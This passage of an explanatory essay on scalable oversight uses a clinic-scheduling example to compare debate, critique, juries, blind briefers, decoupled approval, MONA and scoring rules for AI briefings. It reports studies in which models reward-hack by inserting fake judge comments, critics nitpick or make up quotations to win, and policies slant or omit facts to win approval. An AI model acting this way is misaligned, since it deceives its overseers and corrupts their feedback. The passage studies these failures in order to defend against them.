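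Each side in a trial usually hires its own experts, but US federal judges can also appoint one who works for neither side. Both sides can question this expert. In a 1993 study for the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging found that only about one in five of the judges they surveyed had ever appointed an expert. When judges did, the outcome of the case was almost always consistent with the expert's advice.

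That could mean that the experts were usually right, or that courts deferred to them because they seemed neutral. The study doesn't show which, but the experiments on AI assistance give some reason to worry about deference. An independent expert who briefs the clinic's judges should therefore report how many patients are likely to leave and why, without saying whether the schedule is acceptable. As a related safeguard, US judges can choose not to tell the jury that the court appointed an expert.

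## Having a second AI argue the other side

A trial also protects a jury from one-sided accounts by letting each side answer the other, and several AI safety proposals copy this arrangement. If the clinic's policy tells a judge that "some patients had delays on the day", a second AI system that gains if the judge disapproves has a reason to mention the fifty patients.

### Consultancy, critique and debate

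In consultancy, one AI system argues to a judge for one answer, and the judge can usually ask it questions. The clinic's policy would argue that double-booking was acceptable because it shortened the average wait. If the judge asked whether anyone had suffered, the policy could truthfully reply that 950 of the 1,000 patients waited about ten minutes on the day. Researchers mostly use consultancy as a baseline. It resembles ordinary RLHF, in which one system tries to win approval and nothing contradicts it.

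In a critique, a second system, the critic, adds one message. It reads the policy's account and the clinic's records, then writes that fifty patients waited over two hours and that ten of them stopped coming within a year. The judge reads both messages and decides.

In debate, the exchange continues, and the two systems compete for the verdict. At the clinic, it might go like this:

1. The policy states that double-booking cut the average wait by five days and that some patients had delays.
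2. The opponent replies that fifty patients waited over two hours, and quotes appointment records showing that ten of them never came back.
3. The policy answers that every clinic loses a few patients each year.
4. The opponent claims that the clinic lost only one comparable patient the year before.
5. The judge checks the previous year's records and gives a verdict.

The debaters have reduced a broad question about acceptable conduct to a narrow one about last year's departures, which the judge can check in a few minutes without reading everything the clinic has on file. When OpenAI introduced debate, it described the same process, in which two agents who disagree move to simpler and simpler factual disputes until they reach one that a person can judge directly.

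Developers can then train both systems on the result, rewarding the policy with the judge's approval, *r*, and the opponent with 1 − *r*. This reduces the reward for slant. In the earlier example with three true briefings, the most favourable one won 75% approval and the full one 45%. If an opponent always supplied the missing facts, both would get 45%, so leaving facts out would gain nothing. If the opponent did this nine times in ten, the favourable briefing would average 48%. Under the same RLHF formula, with β still at 0.1, training would then raise its share from 33% to 38%, compared with 79% without an opponent. Omitting the departures would still earn slightly more reward, unless judges also marked the briefing down when the opponent exposed the omission.

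### Why the truth might win

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to debate each other before a human judge. Their central hope is that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false account consistent with everything the opponent might bring up, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw that the judge can verify.

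"AI Safety via Debate" supports the use of debate with an analogy to complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A judge who reads a single argument can settle questions in the class NP, where every "yes" has a proof short enough to check. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can settle questions in PSPACE, a class that most researchers think is much larger. The judge can do this because a perfect debater chooses each statement with every possible reply in mind, so the result of one debate depends on all the debates that could have taken place. For example, if a debate has six statements and each could be any one of ten, the judge reads one debate, but its result depends on a million possible ones.

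Economists have a related result that doesn't require perfect play over a huge tree. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies people who want to influence a decision and can withhold facts but can't misstate them. If there is only one such party, the judge has to be sceptical enough to assume that any facts it withholds would hurt its case. Competition between parties with opposed interests can replace this scepticism, provided that for any mistaken decision, some party would prefer the right one and has the facts to support it. Even a judge who takes every statement at face value will then decide as a fully informed judge would.

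Having more than one informant isn't enough to achieve this. Suppose two software companies compete for the clinic's contract, and both their systems double-book. Each company would criticise the other's waiting times, but neither would mention patients who leave, because that would hurt them both.

Debate can protect the clinic's judges only if the opponent loses when the policy wins. Kovařík and Carey (2019) warn in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that debaters could otherwise gain by cooperating at the expense of accuracy. The opponent also needs access to the same facts. If only the policy can see the appointment records, the opponent has to guess what is missing. The judge must also be able to check disputed points, or they can only choose which system to believe.

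### Experiments with human judges

The experiment most relevant to omission used human debaters. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about a story they couldn't read, with help from people who could. Judges did better with two debaters than with one consultant. Of the mistakes judges made with a consultant, 52% involved a failure to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. The judges could ask anything, but it is hard to ask about evidence you don't know exists. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the same problem with AI consultants.

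An opponent who has read the story can raise evidence without waiting for the right question, but has to use that evidence well. Khan and colleagues traced most of the wrong verdicts in their debates to the debater defending the correct answer, who often overlooked a decisive quotation and chose a weaker one. Michael and colleagues found that judges also made mistakes by ending debates too early, which is a concern if a judge has hundreds of cases to decide.

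Two more recent studies measured people's accuracy before and after they heard from AI systems. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments on unfamiliar topics in science and technology, with 507 people in total. Each person saw only one debate or consultancy. In both studies, the consultant argued for a wrong answer about half the time.

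| Study | Type of help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, debate was especially good at protecting correct beliefs. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer to a judge who had started with the right one, the judge abandoned the right answer about half the time. Judges with mainstream views went from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. For judges with sceptical views, debate's advantage over consultancy was under five points and could be due to chance.

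The result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. The percentages come from 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its improvement could be a drift back towards 50%. Its final score, 53 out of 92, isn't clearly better than guessing. Better evidence comes from another of their experiments, in which people read a debate before discussing it in a group. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 52.0% to 63.0%. That increase wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests, but the two groups' combined final scores are well above chance.

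Other results are less encouraging. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, one of the ten groups read a single argument for each label, with no replies. This one-turn debate neither helped nor hurt them. Carro and colleagues also cite two 2022 experiments in which short debates between people did not make judges more accurate.

Much of the difference may come from whether the debaters had new information to offer. Jain and colleagues used the sentences that their assistant found hardest, so perhaps neither side had anything decisive to say. The debaters in the COVID-19 study could cite reference sources. According to Carro and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helped when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but gave no consistent benefit when the judge could see everything. The clinic's judges haven't read the appointment records, which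 is the kind of situation where debate has worked best.

Debaters who supply missing facts can still slant their presentation. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's arguments to be longer, to use more jargon, to exploit the reader's first impressions, or to contain logical fallacies. The rewritten side argued for the true culprit in half of the rewritten debates and for an innocent suspect in the other half. The evidence in the story stayed the same, but verdicts moved an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side. This average effect was statistically significant, but the effects of the individual techniques were not.

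Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so ordinary rhetoric might have a smaller effect. But training debaters would also select arguments that sway judges. If both debaters learned the same tricks, some of the effect might cancel out.

### When an AI system is the judge

Training needs so many verdicts that developers would probably have an AI model judge most of the debates. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested AI judges with five pairs of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In each pair, the stronger model solved coding or logic problems and criticised the solutions, and the weaker one judged whether they were right.

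| Debating model | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The gains in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from zero.

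Elasky and colleagues think debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic was no better than the judge. These judges also did far less checking once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of testing them. With only five pairs, this explanation is reasonable but not established. In a later version of the work, Elasky and colleagues added maths problems and described the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

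Where debate helped, it lowered the share of wrong answers that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points, without making them reject many more right ones. For training, this is more useful than approving more right answers, because approving a wrong answer teaches the policy to produce more like it. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later replies made no measurable difference. For the clinic, a briefing followed by one independent critique might therefore work about as well as a full debate, and would cost less.

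Carro and colleagues got mixed results when they tested debate with AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew most of the facts already, so debate could not help them much. Gemma's result is more worrying because it suggests a weak judge can be less accurate after hearing both sides than after hearing neither.

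### What training does to the debaters

Most of these experiments used debaters that hadn't been trained on the judge's verdicts. Such training could make an opponent better at finding omissions, but it could also make both debaters better at exploiting the judge's mistakes, which researchers call judge hacking.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to solve maths problems, using a weaker, frozen Gemini model as the judge. When the solver trained alone, the judge approved more and more of its answers while fewer of them were right. The solver had learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge, and less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them.

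The researchers then had the same model also play a critic, whose reward rose when the judge rejected the solution. The fake comments didn't become dominant, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed close to its peak. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the small gain in accuracy, because developers who can't look up the right answers wouldn't know when accuracy had started to fall and they should stop training.

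The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did so and nitpicked instead, because objecting brought more reward. With a weaker judge, it made up quotations from the solution. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will probably learn to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

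*RL on Debate Games Shows Proposal Accuracy Uplift alongside Judge Hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in smaller models. The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. When it had two turns, it agreed with the solution in the first and attacked it in the second, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising, probably because a correct solution was still its best chance of approval.

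Debate training can therefore improve the policy while making the verdicts worse. That might be tolerable if developers used the verdicts only for training, but it would be a serious problem if the clinic also relied on them to decide whether to keep a schedule.

One solution would be a critic that isn't rewarded for winning. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026) tested this without training, by generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On some tasks, selecting solutions for the judge's approval alone lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic corrected this, and selecting the most effective critiques gave no clear further benefit. If this holds up, it would help, because an unrewarded critic has less reason to invent faults. But the main experiments covered only 28 questions, and in preliminary training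 runs by Kenton and colleagues, frozen critics did no better than no critic. It isn't yet clear whether a critic has to train alongside the policy to keep up with it.

### Juries

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that judges' random errors should cancel out over training, and that the danger comes from systematic errors, such as those caused by arguments that play on people's biases or emotions. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) show in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win. They suggest that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

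Diversity among judges matters because voting amplifies a shared bias, as it did with the five judges in the earlier example. A jury protects against a rhetorical trick only if enough of its members are immune to it. If 101 judges vote independently and each has a 54% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 79% of the time. If one debater's rhetoric lowers each judge's chance by 8.6 percentage points, the average shift that Liu and colleagues measured, the majority will be right only about 18% of the time.

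Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts in a vote weighted by each person's confidence, and found that debate raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate didn't raise it further. Among AI judges, discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of mixed models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but didn't help panels of copies of one model. In panels of three copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to abandon a right answer than a wrong one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the benefit may not have come from the different models.

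For the clinic, these results favour asking judges to vote separately before they talk to each other. They also make the choice of judges important, because a hundred people who have always owned a car may all underestimate what a two-hour delay does to someone who depends on the last bus.

### Arguments too long to check

Debate narrows a dispute only if the opponent can find the weak point. Suppose the clinic's policy predicts that few patients will leave next year and supports this with 100 estimates about bus routes, types of appointment and so on. The conclusion depends on all of them, and one is badly wrong. The opponent may have good reason to doubt the forecast without knowing which estimate is wrong. If it can only pick one at random for the judge to check, it has a 1% chance of finding the error, so a dishonest debater can win with such an argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI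 Safety and Security* calls this an obfuscated argument.

Prover-estimator debate is a newer design meant to prevent this. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and doesn't have to point to the error. The prover can challenge a probability as too high or too low, and the debate then continues with that claim. In the clinic example, the estimator could give each of the 100 estimates a 99% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is only 37%, so the estimator has cast serious doubt on the forecast without finding the mistake.

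According to *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, honest play is an equilibrium of this game under some assumptions about the stability of arguments. An argument is stable, roughly, if a small change in its estimates doesn't change its conclusion much. The clinic's forecast is very unstable, because raising each probability from 99% to 99.9% would raise the total from 37% to 90%. The prover would need a more stable argument, such as one based on the rate at which patients left 40 similar clinics. It is sensible to require this, but some true claims may have no stable argument to support them.

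The design also has to work with real models. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play the prover-estimator game on reasoning tasks with long texts. They report that incentives went wrong in practice even though they designed the rewards to match the theory.

Breaking a claim into parts has other limits. Buhl and colleagues point out that people learn some things only by seeing many examples. An experienced receptionist might know which patients won't come back but be unable to explain how. A debater could also change the meaning of a word partway through an argument. "Returned to the clinic" might mean booking another appointment in one place and attending it in another. Both parts could be true, and a judge who checks each one alone wouldn't notice that the meaning had changed.

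### When no fact would settle the dispute

Even if the debaters agree on everything that happened at the clinic, the judge still has to decide whether the shorter waits justified the harm, and can't settle that from appointment records. Neither debater is lying, so truth no longer gives either one an advantage. Kenton and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such questions, where an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

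Vague wording makes it easier for a skilful debater to mislead the judge. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) examined 12 debates in which the judge had chosen the wrong answer to a question about a common misconception. In six of them, the question was ambiguous, and the dishonest debater won by interpreting it to suit its answer. "Was the schedule acceptable?" is at least as ambiguous. The policy could take it to mean "Did most patients benefit?" and the opponent could take it to mean "Did anyone suffer serious harm?"

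A debate can still be useful because it ensures that a judge hears the main considerations on each side. But the verdict may then depend on which side had the better advocate. Developers could measure this by having the two models swap sides. If the same model tends to win whichever side it argues, the verdicts reflect skill in arguing. It might also help to stop the debate once the facts are settled and let judges weigh them without closing speeches.

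Competition can't bring out a consideration that neither debater has thought of. Kenton and colleagues used one model for both roles, which is convenient but makes it likely that both debaters will overlook the same things. If two systems each missed a consideration in 20% of cases, independently of each other, both would miss it in only 4% of cases. Two copies of one system might both miss it in nearly all of the 20%. The critic may also share blind spots with the judge. Elasky and colleagues raised this possibility in the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* and planned to test critics from other model families.

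Suppose both of the clinic's debaters had learned mainly from clinics whose patients drive. They could argue at length about waiting times without considering how patients get home. The judge would have heard two opposing advocates and might feel well informed. An opponent from another developer, or one that started from former patients' accounts instead of the policy's records, would be more likely to raise the question.

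## Separating the briefing from the reward and testing for slant

An opponent reduces the reward for slant, but the policy still gains from any slant the opponent misses. Developers can also address the incentive itself by changing who writes the briefing, what the writer knows or what the writer is rewarded for. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) argues that some things, such as a person's political beliefs, are easy to influence, and that it is hard to say what they ought to be. It therefore recommends removing an AI system's incentive to influence them, instead of trying to reward the right kind of influence. A judge's beliefs about the clinic are a similar case.

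### Separate, blind and restricted briefers

Four designs change the writer or the format and need no new training method.

| Design | Slant it reduces | Slant it misses | Main cost | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen or separately trained briefer | Slant that verdicts would otherwise reinforce | Old habits, and errors the policy learns to exploit | A second model to run and update | None published |
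| Blind briefer | Tilt towards the policy's choice | Tilt towards a type of option | Describing every option, not just one | With human experts only |
| Fixed template | Missing facts, convenient order, switching between counts and percentages | Anything the form doesn't ask for | A new form for each type of case | Yes, for understanding |
| Length limit | Persuasion by sheer volume | Omission, which it makes easier | Lost detail | Yes, for persuasive messages |

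A blind briefer describes the effects of several options without knowing which one the policy chose. At the clinic, it might describe double-booking and reminder calls in random order. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (Neal, 2016) describes an earlier experiment with human experts that suggests why this could help. Researchers gave forensic specialists identical case files but varied which side had supposedly hired them. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the same offenders up to 0.85 standard deviations more dangerous.

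Blinding doesn't remove views the briefer already holds. In Neal's survey of 206 forensic psychologists, 18 would take death-penalty cases from the defence but not the prosecution, and these 18 opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. An AI briefer might favour automated scheduling over phone calls, whichever the policy had chosen. It might also guess what the policy chose, especially if it shares the policy's weights and would have chosen the same schedule.

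Any slant that remains could carry more weight, because people put more trust in blinded experts, who don't know which side wants their opinion. In *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts* (Robertson and Yokum, 2012), 275 mock jurors watched a staged malpractice trial. The jurors found blinded experts more credible, and a blinded expert doubled the odds of a verdict for the side the expert supported.

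A fixed template puts the same headings in every briefing, so the briefer can't skip departures or always open with the shorter wait. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 UK residents the same facts about a medical treatment in either a table or text. Those given the table understood the facts better, by 0.39 standard deviations, but the format didn't change which treatment people would recommend. A template can also make the briefer disclose an unwelcome fact. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reproduces a one-page box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which makes clear that the two main trials together showed no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning or functioning.

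A template also helps when briefings have a length limit. A briefer with only 100 words can blame the limit for omitting the ten lost patients, unless the template reserves a line for the exact number.

### Decoupled approval

If an action can distort the feedback about itself, training may reinforce the distortion. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes drawing two actions independently from the policy. The policy carries out one, and the judge rates the other.

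Suppose well-informed judges would approve of double-booking 45% of the time and reminder calls 60% of the time. Whenever the policy double-books, it sends the judges a cheerful newsletter that raises their approval of anything they rate that day by 20 points. In ordinary training, judges rate what the policy did, so double-booking gets 65% approval and reminder calls get 60%. With decoupled approval, the newsletter raises approval of whichever schedule the judges happen to be asked about, so reminder calls stay 15 points ahead.

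The general argument takes one line. Let *k* be the action the judge rates, δ(*k*) the judge's undistorted approval, and *c* the distortion that the other action causes. Training changes the policy, on average, in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]$$

where ∇log π(*k*) is the change that makes *k* more likely. Averaged over all actions, that change is zero, because probabilities must add up to one. The last term therefore vanishes and takes the distortion with it.

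Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks stored the feedback, so the agents could tamper with it by pushing the blocks. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered in 78% of episodes. The rate was 18% for an agent trained on approval of its own actions and 6% for the decoupled version of the same agent, which matched an agent whose feedback couldn't be altered. A neural network gave the approval, so the experiment doesn't show how human judges would cope.

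The method doesn't carry over directly to briefings. It assumes that the distortion is the same whichever action the judge rates, but a flattering briefing about double-booking raises approval only of double-booking. Uesato and colleagues call such cases "self-aggrandizing actions" and acknowledge that they break the assumption. Someone other than the policy would have to write the briefing on the rated action, and that separate briefer would then provide most of the protection. Decoupling also makes judges more dependent on briefings, because they often have to rate an action that was never taken.

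### Why MONA leaves the approval exposed

Some manipulation takes several steps. The clinic's policy might relabel long waits as "rescheduled visits" in January so that its March briefing can cite a log with few delays. Ordinary reinforcement learning can reward this, because credit for the March approval flows back to the January relabelling. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, block that flow by training each action only on its own immediate reward:

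$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Here *s_i* is the current situation, *r^I* is the instantaneous reward, and *r^A* is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The training is short-sighted, and any foresight comes from the overseer.

In one of the experiments, reward alone produced slant. A language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to pass on the nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113 a year, it mentioned "a very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed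 only "Welsh" to "English", it warned that the same figures left very little disposable income. After training with MONA, changing the nationality didn't affect the decisions.

But the problem came back when approval depended on what a frozen model decided after reading the summary. The policy learned to use tone to steer the frozen model, even with short-sighted training. A frozen briefer that reads the policy's notes could be steered in the same way.

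MONA doesn't protect approval from a slanted briefing, because slanting a briefing takes only one step. The slant immediately raises approval of the action described, so short-sighted training rewards it in full. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves an incentive to make a human rater expect good results. They also say that letting the agent explain its action before the overseer approves it can make this kind of exploitation more likely.

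MONA may even make the overseer's predictions matter more, since it deliberately keeps real outcomes out of the approval. Farquhar and colleagues disagree with Liang and colleagues in considering an overseer's own prediction safer than simulated outcomes. Farquhar's group would rather rely on foresight and deal with one-step manipulation by other means, such as better oversight. This leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved for a judge who can't foresee departures without help.

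A learned approver also has to be good enough to teach the task. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced the perfect approval in one of MONA's simple grid worlds with a trained model. The best version never exploited the reward, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Short training may explain much of the failure, since Heath used 1,536 steps and the original study used about a million. Neither study used human judges.

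### Paying the briefer for accuracy

A briefer could instead earn its reward from how well its forecasts match what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a harm has probability *p* and the briefer reports *q*, the average penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2$$

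Suppose the harm has a probability of 0.2. The average penalty is 0.16 for reporting 0.2 and 0.1825 for reporting 0.05. Reporting the true probability gives the lowest average penalty, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. But understating the harm as 0.05 adds only 0.0225 to the average penalty. If the briefer's reward is the approval rate minus *w* times the penalty, reporting 0.05 increases the average reward whenever it raises approval by more than 0.0225*w*. That threshold is 2.25 percentage points when *w* is 1 and 22.5 points when *w* is 10.

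A heavier weight shrinks the understatement but doesn't remove it. If approval falls by *g* for each unit of reported probability, the report that earns the most reward is *p* − *g*/2*w*, or zero if that is negative. Suppose *p* is 0.2 and each extra ten points of reported risk lowers approval by five points, so *g* is 0.5. The briefer would then report a risk of zero with *w* at 1, 0.15 with *w* at 5, and 0.175 with *w* at 10. A small enough understatement always raises the reward, because the gain grows in proportion to the understatement and the penalty grows with its square.

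*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies this conflict using a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor will rent if rain is likely. The solution is to adjust the forecaster's pay to cancel out whatever they gain from the decision. Developers can do this more simply by not rewarding the briefer for approval. However, Boutilier's guarantee of honest reporting requires knowing what the expert stands to gain. With only rough knowledge, the method can only limit how far the expert will misreport. A briefer built from a model that has already learned to seek approval might still favour approval, to a degree that nobody has measured.

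It also takes many forecasts to tell which briefer is more accurate. In four cases out of five the harm does not occur, and the report of 0.05 scores better than the honest one. The honest briefer's expected lead reaches two standard errors only after about 114 independent forecasts.

### What accuracy scores miss

If the clinic rejects a schedule, nobody learns what it would have done. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, explains how a forecaster can exploit this even if it cares only about its score. Suppose that reminder calls have a 50% chance of keeping every patient, double-booking has a 25% chance, and the judge picks whichever forecast looks better. If the forecaster is honest, the judge picks reminder calls and the average Brier penalty is 0.25. If the forecaster claims that reminder calls have only a 20% chance, the judge picks double-booking, so the false forecast is never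 scored. The average penalty falls to 0.1875 because the result of double-booking is easier to predict.

One remedy is to give every option some chance of going ahead, but *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that this makes decisions less efficient. It would also mean sometimes choosing a schedule that everyone expects to harm patients. Hudson instead uses two forecasters and rewards each one with its own score minus the other's. Steering the judge towards a predictable option then raises both scores equally, so neither forecaster's reward increases. This worked in a toy environment, and the theory assumes that both forecasters know the same things.

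A forecast can also change what it predicts. If a briefing warns that patients without cars will leave, a receptionist might phone them, and they might stay. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that when a forecast affects the outcome, the best-scoring forecast is generally not honest. In their simulations, errors of more than 5–10% were common. For yes-or-no questions where the forecast has limited influence, they can design scores that bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like. They prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

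An older proposal might help with both problems. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a question-answering AI that chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it. The clinic could hide a random tenth of its briefings from everyone and score only those. The briefer couldn't raise its score by influencing a decision, because nobody would see the scored forecasts. However, people would make a tenth of the decisions without a briefing.

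Outcomes also arrive too late for most training. If developers scored the clinic's briefings after a month, they would reward a prediction of no departures even if people left later. They could instead score briefings about clinics that began double-booking years ago, as long as the results weren't in the model's training data.

Finally, a forecast score doesn't measure emphasis or omissions. A briefer can report the right probability in the last line of a page about shorter waits, or forecast everything except departures. Hudson, Sosis and Petrov (2026), in *Decision-Relevant Predictions*, prove that no score for a single agent can guarantee that the agent reports the outcomes that matter to a decision. Sometimes no further detail would change the judge's mind, so the simplest report has to earn the top score. But an agent can then submit the simplest report every time, and the judge can't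 tell from the score when the agent has left out something important.

Their solution is to reward a second agent for adding detail that changes the decision, and to reduce the first agent's reward when that happens. In one test, Claude Opus 5 chose software tests to help Claude Sonnet 5 compare two programs without seeing the code. When simply asked for tests, Opus gave nearly 14 on average. Prompts that described the reward scheme produced fewer tests and more accurate verdicts than ordinary prompts, although the researchers never ran the second agent's turn. All the judges were AI models. A vivid but minor detail might sway a human judge, so one version of the scheme lets the first agent reply with details that change the decision back.

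### The swing test

Whatever the design, developers need to find out how much slant is left and whether it affects verdicts. They could combine four tests.

| Test | Slant it catches | Slant it misses | Main cost | Tests on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing test | Wording, order or omissions that change verdicts | Facts missing from both versions | 200 judges per action | Yes, but not to screen training verdicts |
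| Panel with full evidence | Any gap between the briefing and the record | Facts missing from the record | About 60 hours per case | Only in related forms, such as deliberative polls |
| Later outcomes | Forecasts that lean one way | Emphasis, and actions nobody took | A long wait and follow-up calls | Yes, for human forecasters |
| Automatic audit | Changes in order and wording | Facts that no version includes | Mostly computing time | People have checked some of the scoring |

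In a swing test, developers divide judges at random, show each half a differently slanted briefing about the same action, and compare approval rates. Suppose that 75 of 100 judges approve after reading that "some patients had delays on the day", and 45 of another 100 approve after reading about the ten lost patients. The swing is 30 points, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75\times0.25}{100}+\frac{0.45\times0.55}{100}}\approx0.066$$

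or 6.6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 17 to 43 points.

With 100 judges a side, the test has a good chance of detecting a swing only if it is about 20 points or more. Detecting a seven-point swing would take about 800 judges a side. Developers could instead average over many actions. With 50 actions and new judges for each, the standard error of the average swing would be about one point. This would show whether favourable wording generally sways these judges, but not which verdicts it changed.

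Testing judges with two deliberately opposed briefings shows how far slant could move a verdict. To find out whether the policy's own briefing is slanted, developers should compare it with one that an independent person wrote from the same records.

If a verdict swings by 30 points, developers shouldn't train on it as it stands. Averaging the two results would give 60%, but that figure would depend on which two briefings somebody chose. Discarding such cases is also risky, because verdicts probably swing most when an action helps many people a little and harms a few people badly, and those are the cases where the policy most needs training.

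It would be better to send such cases to judges who have more time and fuller evidence, and train on their verdicts. If those verdicts still swing when only the wording changes, developers should give them little weight. Developers should also decide in advance how large a swing sends a case back, for instance one whose confidence interval lies entirely above ten points. Otherwise they might send back only the verdicts they dislike.

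### Fuller evidence and later outcomes

To catch facts that both versions omit, developers could give a separate panel the appointment records, the complaints and interviews with former patients. If 30 new people spent two hours each on every case, 20 cases would take 1,200 hours, and the standard error of the panel's average approval would be about two points.

The most useful measure is the change during training in the gap between ordinary judges' approval and the panel's. If ordinary judges' approval rises from 60% to 71% while the panel's stays at 45%, the policy has probably improved its descriptions but not its conduct. Developers should never train on the panel's verdicts, because the panel would no longer be an independent check.

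A year later, developers can compare each briefing with what happened. Honest error alone would lead at least 16 of 20 briefings to understate the harm less than 1% of the time. But judges are more likely to approve an action when its forecast happens to be too optimistic, so approved actions will tend to turn out worse than forecast even if the briefer is honest. The hidden briefings avoid this bias because they can't affect which actions go ahead.

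### Automatic audits

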